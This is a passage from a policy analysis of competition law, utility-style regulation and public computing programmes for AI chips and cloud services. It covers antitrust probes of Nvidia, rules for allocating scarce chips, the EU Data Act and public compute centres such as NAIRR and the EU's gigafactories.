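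The department is interested in three other acquisitions because they involve software that developers use alongside the chips. Run:ai makes programs that help AI chips run more efficiently. SchedMD, which Nvidia bought in December 2025, maintains open-source software that helps run supercomputers. Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish and download AI models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to NDTV, officials have asked whether that purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to harm rivals.

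The harm could be subtle. If models on Hugging Face came ready to run on Nvidia's chips but needed extra work on AMD's, many developers would choose Nvidia without comparing the hardware. Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds, and that SchedMD's software will remain open. Customers could enforce these promises much more easily if they were conditions of a settlement. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so officials still have time to seek such conditions or sue.

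The Justice Department had filed no antitrust suit against Nvidia by early December 2026. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, Semafor reported that one of the department's antitrust investigations focused specifically on Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Asked later about illegal chip sales, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that Nvidia was not a target and called it a "good corporate citizen". Vaidyanathan's *Nvidia is 'not a target of any DOJ investigation'* treats the antitrust reviews as separate.

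The lawyers investigating Nvidia's sales practices work for Blanche, who works for President Trump. Trump owns Nvidia shares and campaigned for Huang's return, though NDTV found no indication that he was involved in the antitrust investigation. If the Justice Department is reluctant to act, state attorneys general and injured companies can bring their own cases under American law, but a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for next year's chips might hesitate to sue first.

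### France, the European Union and China

French officials raided Nvidia's premises in September 2023, and the investigation was still open when the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), published its annual report for 2024. In a study quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia could face antitrust charges in France*, the authority had set out concerns about chip suppliers, including unfair contract terms, discrimination between customers, dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The study listed these as risks and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law.

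In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the inquiry was nearly finished, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. His staff must now either close the case or issue a statement of objections, a formal accusation that Nvidia can contest. A final decision often takes another year or more after that, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The authority can accept binding promises from the company or fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $21.6 billion based on Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year revenue of about $216 billion, but most fines are far below the limit.

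The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and approved it without conditions, but Nvidia still sued over the review. Run:ai's revenue was too low for the deal to meet the EU's or Italy's thresholds for merger review. Italy called it in under a special power and referred it to the Commission, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. In its application, published on EUR-Lex, Nvidia argues that the Commission misread the merger regulation and ignored a 2024 judgment limiting such referrals. Its lawyers told the judges that the review was an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers, according to MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*.

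An AI start-up may have valuable technology but almost no sales, so merger-review thresholds based on revenue can miss the purchase of a future competitor. If Nvidia wins this lawsuit, it could buy such start-ups with less risk of a European review. The Commission has a reasonable argument for reviewing these purchases, but Nvidia also has a reasonable complaint that a buyer should know in advance which authorities can stop a deal.

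A General Court judgment of September 2026 gives the Commission more room to act once it has jurisdiction. The court upheld the Commission's decision to block the travel company Booking from buying a flight agency, even though Booking's dominance was in hotels. Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds The Prohibition Of Booking/eTraveli* reports that the Commission can now block a purchase in a neighbouring market if it strengthens a dominant company's wider set of products and makes future competition less likely. Officials could use similar reasoning against a dominant chip designer that bought the software and platforms around its chips.

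China's case against Nvidia also comes from a merger. Chinese officials approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that it kept supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia also had to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving it, according to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations*. China began its investigation in December 2024, days after the United States tightened its chip controls. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law but did not say which condition Nvidia had breached.

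The Tech Portal's *China’s regulator finds Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law after preliminary probe* (2025) says that a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of annual revenue could reach several billion dollars. Officials would have to count sales outside China to reach that amount, because Nvidia's Chinese sales were about $17 billion in the year before the finding, and 10 per cent of that is $1.7 billion.

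The announcement came during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid. Two months later, the White House said that China had agreed, as part of the trade truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies, including the antitrust ones. If a government can trade a competition case for tariff concessions, the case serves its foreign policy at least as much as it protects customers. Nvidia may still have broken its promises, and American export controls may have made some of them impossible to keep.

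### Cloud companies and the AI developers they finance

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had used its power to demand contracts and internal documents, and the report revealed terms that the companies had kept confidential. The investors received shares or rights to revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

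FTC staff identified three concerns about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could raise the cost of moving to another cloud, because of the contracts and the technical work. The cloud companies could also learn their partners' sensitive technical and business information. But the report did not find any partnership illegal, and the FTC imposed no remedy.

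Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined similar partnerships as possible mergers and mostly found that it lacked the authority to go further. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for review. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because it did not think Microsoft had gained control over OpenAI's policy. A large investor can apparently tie a developer closely to its cloud without British law treating the arrangement as a merger.

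The CMA found clearer problems in cloud services generally, concluding in July 2025 that competition was not working well in a British market where Amazon and Microsoft each held up to 40 per cent. It found that less than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year, and that fees for moving data, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licences made switching harder. It recommended that officials consider both companies for a regime that imposes duties without proof of abuse. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the EU's version of this regime.

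### Can competition law reach the most concentrated suppliers?

Most of these cases concern Nvidia and the cloud companies, but concentration is highest further up the supply chain. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the suppliers there because they are "in foreign or state hands", but the claim about foreign ownership is largely wrong. He argues separately that merger review cannot create a second lithography company.

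In April 2015 Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, two of the largest makers of chip factory equipment, abandoned their planned merger. The US Justice Department had told them that their proposed concessions would not replace the competition the merger would remove. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a Japanese-owned British company that licenses circuit designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. British and EU officials were also investigating, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. In both cases the companies withdrew under pressure from regulators, before any court had ruled on the merger.

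Japan's competition authority approved ASML's 2013 purchase of Cymer, the Californian company that makes its light sources, only after receiving promises about fair dealings with competitors. In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. Several of their employees went to prison. Micron, another memory maker, avoided prosecution by cooperating. The three companies now make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

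A foreign supplier usually has to obey a large market's competition laws if it sells there, because it has customers and property to lose. This gives authorities in the United States, the EU, Japan and China a good deal of power over the chip industry. A smaller country may have an equally good law but be unable to make a supplier obey it, because most companies would rather stop selling there than change how they operate worldwide.

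Akimitsu's argument about state control is stronger. In 2013, American buyers won about $147 million from Chinese vitamin C makers that had fixed prices, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2021 because Chinese law had required the companies to fix them. Buyers of gallium would probably face the same obstacle. If a Chinese exporter refuses to deliver because its government has denied a licence, an American judge is unlikely to punish the exporter, and the Chinese government is generally immune from such a suit.

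### Why a merger is easier to stop than a monopoly

A court that blocks a merger leaves two working companies as they were. The law also makes mergers between large competitors fairly easy to challenge. When two companies combine, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises by twice the product of their market shares:

ΔHHI = 2 × s₁ × s₂

In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory and Micron about 17. A merger between them would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by 2 × 33 × 17, or 1,122 points, to about 5,000. American guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies would then have to rebut that presumption.

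ASML scores 10,000 on the same index, but no presumption applies to it. It became the only seller of EUV machines by developing them when its competitors gave up. A competition authority can prosecute ASML only if it abuses its position. Even after a proven abuse, a judge could not create a competitor by dividing ASML in two, since both halves would need the same engineers, specialised suppliers and customers. Blocking the mergers of Applied Materials and Arm preserved buyers' existing choices without adding any.

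Some dominant companies are easier to divide because they grew partly by buying other companies. Nvidia's networking business comes largely from Mellanox, which it bought, and could probably survive on its own. A separate Mellanox would have no reason to favour customers who bought Nvidia's accelerators. But a court would first have to find an abuse and decide that a milder order would not end it. Even after a break-up, Nvidia would still design most of the world's AI accelerators.

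### What the Bell decree achieved

A court can order a monopolist to share its technology, which is a milder remedy than breaking it up but a stronger one than ordering it to change its conduct. The best-studied example is the case against Bell, the American telephone monopoly. The government sued Bell in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, and asked the court to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing company. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell for military research, lobbied against the separation. The two sides settled in January 1956. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

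Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, examined what other companies did with the 7,820 patents. New patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so the researchers counted citations by companies other than Bell. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and field of technology that had received equally many citations before the lawsuit. The effect of the decree is the difference between two changes:

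Effect = (Bell after − Bell before) − (others after − others before)

Subtracting the change in citations to the comparison patents removes general trends, such as the rapid growth of electronics in the 1950s. The method works if, without the decree, citations to Bell's patents would have followed the same trend as citations to the comparison patents, as they had before it. In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

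The researchers found that the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Newcomers to Bell's own industry could use its inventions free of charge, but they had hardly anyone to sell telephone equipment to because Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric. They concluded that compulsory licensing works only if the dominant company can't keep competitors out by other means.

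A court could order Nvidia to let AMD and others run CUDA programs on their own chips, which would remove a large obstacle for customers who want to switch suppliers. But the order might achieve little if Nvidia had already reserved most of the available memory and packaging capacity. An effective order would probably have to cover both the software and the supply contracts.

The study is a limited guide because citations measure invention only roughly and do not measure prices. The decree also banned Bell from other industries, so Bell's absence, as well as the free patents, may have encouraged some newcomers. Much of what makes a chip supplier hard to replace is not in its patents. A free licence from ASML would not give a newcomer ASML's network of suppliers or its experience of keeping the machines running.

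### Competition law and cooperation on safety

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argue in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that competition authorities have neglected compute, although it suits their methods better than other inputs to AI do. Chips are easier to measure than data, whose value depends on how unusual and recent it is. Remedies are also easier, because a company can sell a data centre or give competitors access to it, while engineers transferred to a new owner may leave and sharing data can violate people's privacy. The Groq deal illustrates their point about engineers.

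Stronger enforcement could improve AI safety by keeping any one company from controlling who can build advanced systems. It could also do harm if more competitors had access to chips and this increased the pressure to release models before testing them properly. Belfield and Hua show that competition law is practical for compute, but not which of these effects would be larger.

Competition law may stop companies from cooperating on safety. For example, the leading chip designers might agree to put the same security features in every accelerator. Belfield and Hua think such an agreement can be lawful if the companies design it carefully, but warn that a badly designed one could exclude newcomers. That might happen if the features relied on patents that the established companies owned and would not license cheaply.

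An agreement about whom to supply or how much to produce is riskier. If three memory makers jointly refused to sell to a developer with poor safety practices, a court might well treat this as an illegal boycott, whatever their motives. A joint promise by developers to train fewer or smaller models could look like a cartel that limits output. Each company may decide this alone, but it risks losing business to a competitor that doesn't.

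This suspicion is partly justified, because companies that want to weaken a rival have a reason to call it unsafe, and the memory makers have conspired before. EU law does allow agreements that bring technical progress and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, provided the restrictions are necessary and leave some competition. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a plan. The department's answer does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so companies planning anything as drastic as a joint limit on training would probably want a law that expressly allowed it.

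## Utility-style duties on chip and cloud suppliers

An electricity company normally has to supply everyone in its area on published terms, even if it has never mistreated a customer. Lawmakers could place similar standing duties on companies that sell chips or rent out computing. A start-up that a supplier had passed over could then complain that the supplier broke a rule, without having to prove that the supplier was dominant and had abused its position.

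AT&T charged rival internet providers a high price for using its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply, so the rivals could hardly compete. In 2009, the US Supreme Court rejected their antitrust claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to argue that AI suppliers need rules set in advance. They expect antitrust claims to face similar problems when a company refuses to sell to a competitor, or serves it last, during a shortage.

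No strict test has ever defined what counts as a utility. According to Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), American law has applied utility principles to railways, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths. These businesses usually supply something that many other activities need, sell services rather than goods, and face little effective competition. Cloud computing fits this description well. Nvidia's accelerators fit it less well because they are goods, which customers can store or resell. TSMC is closer to a traditional utility than Nvidia because it sells a manufacturing service.

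### Four duties and where they would apply

Sitaraman stresses that utility law never had a single set of rules for every industry. In a 2024 article, he and Narechania propose different duties for different parts of the supply chain.

| Duty | Chip designers and foundries | Cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Yes, while chips are scarce | Yes, with uniform public prices |
| Separate ownership | Not from cloud services, for now | From AI models and applications |
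| Interoperability | Possible, but no specific rule | Easier moves between clouds |
| Price control | No specific proposal | No specific proposal |

**Equal treatment** means serving similar customers, including the supplier's own businesses, on similar terms. Regulated companies used to file their prices publicly and could not charge anyone a different amount. Without a rule on prices, a supplier could escape its duty to serve a customer by quoting a price too high for the customer to pay.

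Uniform prices would change the cloud business a good deal. The large cloud companies give private discounts to customers who promise to spend a certain amount, and free credits to some others, according to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (2025), Nie, Skeadas and colleagues worry mainly about the free or heavily discounted computing that some AI developers get through partnerships. Uniform prices would help developers without such a partner, but start-ups might lose their free credits. A regulator could reasonably allow discounts for large orders that cost less to serve, provided every customer of that size could get them.

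A rule that covered only prices would not stop suppliers from delivering to favoured customers first. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, the Federal Trade Commission found that large cloud companies had put big companies they had invested in ahead of smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips. Vanderbilt Law School describes a proposed duty for AI model providers that covers access, delay and quality of service as well as cost. A duty for chip and cloud suppliers would need to cover all of these too.

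A duty to serve customers would also need exceptions. A cloud company should be able to turn away a customer who is preparing a cyberattack, for example. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Nie and colleagues cite Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, as an example of the power cloud companies have over speech. If an outside body could review refusals, customers could appeal and companies could still act quickly in an emergency.

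**Separate ownership** removes a supplier's reason to favour its own business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they would not put their own coal ahead of another mine's. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to equal-treatment rules where practical, because a regulator can check whether a company owns a forbidden business much more easily than it can compare thousands of deliveries. They would let one company own both chip design and cloud services for now, in case joint development brings technical benefits. Under their proposal, Google could keep its TPUs and cloud but would have to give up its AI models.

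The railways' experience also shows how a company can get around such a rule. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only held shares. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and Microsoft has one in OpenAI, so a separation law that ignored shareholdings would not cover the most important partnerships.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she published in October 2026, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. It would also ban cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles. Jayapal confirmed in December that Amazon Web Services would have to choose one and sell the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). She has not introduced the act as a bill, and it does not define "AI company", as Broadband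 Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would instead make the dominant technology companies sell their entire cloud businesses.

**Interoperability** makes it easier to leave a supplier. Telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's networks, so a customer of a new company could still reach everyone. They also had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest common software interfaces for clouds, which would let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a way to run CUDA programs on hardware from Nvidia's competitors.

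**Price control** is the most demanding duty. A regulator usually starts with the revenue a company needs to cover its costs and earn a fair return:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + r × K

Here K is the money invested in equipment and r is the permitted rate of return. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of accelerators, spends $1 billion a year running them and may earn 10 per cent. If the accelerators last five years, they lose $2 billion of value a year, so the company may collect $4 billion in the first year. If newer chips make them obsolete in two years, it may collect $7 billion. A regulator that misjudged how long the accelerators would last could let the company collect billions too much or leave it unable to replace its equipment.

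Controlling the price at only one step in the supply chain may also help cloud companies rather than the developers who rent from them. Suppose there are too few accelerators for everyone, and the last developer to get one would pay $5 an hour for it. If a regulator halved the price of Nvidia's chips, cloud companies could still charge $5 an hour and keep the savings.

### Sharing out 100 chips

A duty to treat customers equally does not settle how many chips each should get. Suppose a supplier has 100 chips, and three customers order 90, 40 and 20. The supplier could fill the same proportion of each order, which would be two-thirds because the orders total 150. Or it could set the same cap for every customer and fill each order up to that cap. A cap of 40 would use all 100 chips, with the customers getting 40, 40 and 20.

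If the chips were auctioned, and the large customer would pay up to $50,000 per chip, the middle one $40,000 and the small one $35,000, the price would rise to $40,000. The large customer would buy 90 chips and the middle one the remaining ten. In a queue, the allocation would depend on who ordered first.

| Rule | Large customer (needs 90) | Middle customer (needs 40) | Small customer (needs 20) |
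|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 60 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Equal cap | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Auction | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Queue, largest first | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Queue, smallest first | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Dividing supply in proportion to orders gives customers a reason to exaggerate their orders. If the large customer orders 180 chips instead of 90, its share rises from 60 to 75, while the other two customers' shares fall to 16.7 and 8.3. If all three double their orders, nobody gains, but the supplier sees orders for 300 chips and may build factories for demand that doesn't exist.

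With an equal cap, the large customer gets 40 chips whether it orders 90 or 180. The small customer could get 33 by doubling its order, but it needs only 20, so it gains nothing unless it can resell the rest. A customer can get around the cap by posing as two. If the large customer orders 45 chips through each of two subsidiaries, the cap falls to 26.7 and together they get 53.3. Under proportional shares, splitting gains nothing, since the two subsidiaries would get 30 each. A regulator therefore has to check customers' needs if it uses proportional shares and their ownership if it uses a cap.

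An auction discourages exaggeration because bidders have to pay for what they win. But it favours customers with more money, who don't always have the best use for the chips. A rich company might also bid high to keep chips away from a competitor. If the normal price was $30,000 per chip, the auction would earn the supplier an extra $1 million on these 100 chips, which would make shortages more profitable.

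A queue rewards customers who can commit to an order earliest. It also rewards those at the front for ordering more than they need, since the large customer could order 100 chips and leave none for anyone else. Requiring a deposit would make inflated orders more expensive, but companies with plenty of cash could pay it most easily.

The equal cap looks best for start-ups, but it can waste chips. If the large customer's project needs 90 chips working together, 40 may be of little use to it. A regulator would have to publish whichever rule it chose before the supplier saw the orders. An auditor with the order book could then recalculate every customer's share. That would be a considerable improvement on current practice, where Nvidia decides which customers are ready.

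### Switching clouds in the European Union

The EU's Data Act already imposes some of these duties on cloud companies. Its rules on switching providers have applied since 12 September 2025. A cloud company may not require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. It must keep the service running during the move and give the customer at least 30 more days afterward to retrieve data.

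The technical duties depend on the service. A company that rents out basic computing must take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches get comparable results from the new provider. Providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Services built for a single customer are exempt from some of these duties.

Cloud companies may currently charge departing customers only the direct cost of the move. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring data. Customers who use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

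The Data Act seems to have affected prices before its rules applied. In early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging departing customers worldwide to take their data out, and Amazon mentioned the Data Act when it did so. British officials were investigating the same fees, so the Data Act may not be the only cause. In September 2025 Google also made transfers between clouds free for European and British customers who use several at once, which is more than the law requires. Amazon had already dropped its exit fee for customers leaving altogether when the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator complained, also in September 2025, that the fee locks in developers.

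Lower data-transfer fees do not show that more customers are switching, and the fees were never a large obstacle for AI developers. At a typical price of 5 cents per gigabyte, transferring a million gigabytes costs $50,000, or 0.05% of the cost of a $100 million training run. A developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud may still owe a penalty for ending the contract early, because the Data Act does not treat that penalty as a switching charge. The Act also does not ensure that another cloud has accelerators available. It probably helps a retailer with a large database more than a company training a new model.

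The EU's Digital Markets Act sets stricter rules for dominant platforms and covers cloud computing, but when Manganelli (2026) examined it in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, the Commission had not designated any large cloud company as a gatekeeper for its cloud services. Manganelli blames the law's design, which suits platforms that connect two groups of users, such as app stores. Because a cloud company is one stage in a chain of suppliers, he argues for a separate duty of neutrality.

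### Investment and fast-changing products

Regulation could discourage the investment that would end a shortage. The American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that the current cloud market lowers costs for customers, and that aggressive regulation could take away this benefit. It argues for using existing antitrust law against particular bad practices instead.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that dominant companies also discourage investment, because investors avoid start-ups that such a company could easily crush. They point to the early internet, where rules requiring equal treatment and separating network owners from internet businesses helped many new services grow. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* describes the two as distinct sectors during the dot-com boom, when telecommunications companies rushed to expand their networks. Separate ownership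 didn't stop those companies from investing, and if anything they built too much.

The record of price control is worse. By the 1970s, American railways needed permission to change many of their rates and to close lines that lost money. These rules contributed to a series of bankruptcies, including Penn Central's in 1970. After Congress relaxed them in 1980, the railways' finances recovered and average freight rates, adjusted for inflation, fell. Better technology and the closure of little-used lines also helped, but this history offers little support for controlling the price of AI chips.

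Interoperability has worked better in telephones. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let Americans connect other companies' devices to AT&T's network, which opened the way for independent makers of answering machines and modems. The economist Brian Viard found that when toll-free numbers became portable in 1993, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free numbers relative to its other contracts. Neither change required the FCC to work out what a telephone call should cost.

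High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* objects that separating cloud services would solve nothing and that the comparison with railways is wrong. The objection has some merit. A railway carries coal, but each large cloud company offers hundreds of products, and Ramzanali admits that the boundary between basic computing and the software tools built on it has long been blurry. A law that separated AI models from clouds would be easier to apply than one that separated every database or security program.

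Critics also worry that AI changes too fast for regulators. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the industry's structure is stable even though its products change quickly, and that companies will have more political power to resist rules if lawmakers wait. The first claim has held up fairly well, since Nvidia, TSMC and ASML still dominate their steps of the supply chain two years later. But the tightest bottleneck moved from packaging to memory in that time. A law that named only chip designers and foundries could have missed the memory makers just when their customers most needed protection. Congress could instead write the duties into law and have a regulator decide each year which steps have supply scarce enough for the duties to apply.

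### Expertise and capture

A new regulator would know much less about chips than Nvidia does. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that an agency can at least hire engineers and revise its rules, while a judge must rely on the evidence in one case. They acknowledge that equal treatment is hard to police, partly because customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Regular audits would help because the auditor could look for favouritism without waiting for a complaint.

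A regulator's expertise won't help if it sides with the companies. In 1935 Congress extended railway-style regulation to lorries, with the railways' support, and for decades the Interstate Commerce Commission used its powers to limit competition from new haulage firms. The FCC also protected AT&T before requiring it to open its network. In 1955 the FCC upheld the company's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to stop others in the room from overhearing. A court overturned that decision the next year.

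Licensing new companies is especially open to this kind of abuse. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives some good reasons for licences, such as safety and avoiding waste. American railways, for example, built competing lines at great expense and then went bankrupt or merged. But chip customers in 2026 had too few suppliers, and a licensing requirement that kept out another would have made their position worse.

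Under Jayapal's charter proposal, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and its charter would need renewal after ten years. This would give elected officials a strong sanction against a company that abused its power, but they could also use it to threaten one that had done nothing wrong. Every large AI company would therefore have another reason to seek their favour. Separation and public price lists carry less of this risk because they leave officials fewer individual favours to grant.

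### Suppliers in other countries

Utility regulation works best when the supplier can't leave. A water company's pipes and customers are in the same place, and many data centres are in the same jurisdiction as their regulators. But a chip passes through several countries before it reaches a customer. An American regulator could require SK Hynix to treat its American customers equally, but would find it much harder to stop the company from serving a Korean customer first.

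Governments may also disagree about what equal treatment means. The American rule on H200 exports already requires Nvidia to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. If Taiwan and the EU each demanded the same priority for their own companies, TSMC could not obey all three governments during a shortage. A shared rule among the countries that make and buy most of the world's advanced chips would avoid this problem, but each government would have to let foreign customers compete equally with its own.

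## Public computing centres and state shareholdings

A government that distrusts private control of compute can set up its own computing centres or take shares in the companies that supply chips and AI. A public computing centre lets officials or scientists decide who gets time on the machines. A shareholding gives the state a claim on profits and sometimes voting rights, but the company's managers still choose their customers.

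### Four public computing programmes

The United States, the EU, Britain and India all offer researchers and companies free or subsidised computing. The British and Indian capacity figures below are from 2025.

| | United States | European Union | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | AI factories and planned gigafactories | AI Research Resource | IndiaAI Mission |
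| Capacity | No fixed size; more than 800 projects since 2024 | About 24,000 H100-equivalents at JUPITER, the largest site | 5,448 Nvidia chips at Isambard-AI, the largest site | More than 38,000 AI chips |
| Public money | No permanent budget; $100 million for regional hubs | Up to €10 billion planned for gigafactories | More than £1 billion for expansion by 2030 | About $1.25 billion over five years, for the whole mission |
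| Who runs the machines | Universities, agencies and companies | Public research centres; private consortia for gigafactories | Universities | Private cloud companies |
| Who allocates time | National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners | EuroHPC and the host countries | The national research funder and the science ministry | A division of the IT ministry |
| Who can review decisions | NSF's inspector general and Congress | EU courts, auditors and the Ombudsman | National Audit Office and Parliament | Auditor general and Parliament |

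The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, mostly gives researchers access to machines that others own. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that more than 25 private partners have taken part since the pilot began in January 2024. Nvidia alone pledged $30 million worth of computing and software at the start. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot still lacks permanent legal status. A programme that relies on gifts from chip and cloud companies can help researchers a lot, but it is poorly placed to challenge those companies.

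NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay mainly for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and charities pool the resources to build and run the computers.

India's government subsidises time on chips that private cloud companies own and decides which applicants get the subsidy, so it can expand access quickly without building anything. Britain paid for machines at Bristol and Cambridge, which gives it firmer control, but the funding has not been steady. In August 2024 a new government withdrew £800 million promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and ten months later it promised up to £750 million for one. Voters could hold ministers responsible for both decisions, but a laboratory that had planned its research around the machine had little choice but to wait.

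The reviewers in the table mostly check spending and procedure. They will seldom rule that one project deserved the computing hours that went to another, so the decision rests almost entirely with the scientists and officials who rank the applications. Publishing the criteria and giving a written reason for each refusal would take little effort, and would give applicants more explanation than Nvidia's customers get.

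### Europe's gigafactories

EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers together with member states, wants to support up to seven much larger sites. Each would need the equivalent of 75,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Independent experts help evaluate the bids, and EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the European Commission and the participating countries, makes the awards.

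Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies will buy a guaranteed share of the computing time. Public money may cover at most 35 per cent of the investment, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. This arrangement is closer to a public contract than to a public computing centre. EuroHPC and the member states can decide who uses the hours they buy, but their influence over the remaining hours depends on the contracts.

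Some governments will have several roles in the EU's AI gigafactories. Spain's central government belongs to a bidding consortium with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, Telefónica and others, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also lists Spain among the 18 countries that have agreed to buy computing time. Unless Spain stays out of the award decision, it will also judge its own consortium's bid.

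Funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is far from certain. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each of four smaller ones and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, or up to €5 billion in all. Member states must at least match this, but by the end of July 2026 they had pledged only about €3 billion. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) counted just €1 billion as committed. Nine countries pledged nothing. The Dutch government said its budget had no room, and preferred not to commit to a large advance reservation.

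El Derecho reports that bids for the larger projects are now due by 30 December 2026, and TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that bids for the smaller ones are now due by 4 February 2027. The winners should begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, according to Agence Europe. If they sign in mid-2027, some may not open until the end of 2028.

### Small beside the private sites, and built from the same chips

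JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but its AI capacity is only about 0.5 per cent of what Google owned at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI said in July 2025 that it was running 230,000 AI chips at its Colossus site in Memphis, and it has since built a second, larger site. A European gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than half the size of the Memphis site in July 2025, more than a year before the EU's bidding closes.

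The seven gigafactories together would have the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s if they reached their target sizes. That is 12 per cent of Google's end-2025 holdings and about 3 per cent of the world total at that time. The share will be smaller when they open, since private companies are still buying.

Public centres can be useful without matching Google. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects her agency to be "priced out" of the largest systems. She wants researchers to have broad access to systems just below that level, close enough that a promising idea can move up to the largest ones. This is a sensible aim for universities and young companies. A start-up that Nvidia or a cloud company had turned away could test its idea at a public centre, though it probably couldn't train a model there that competes with the largest ones.

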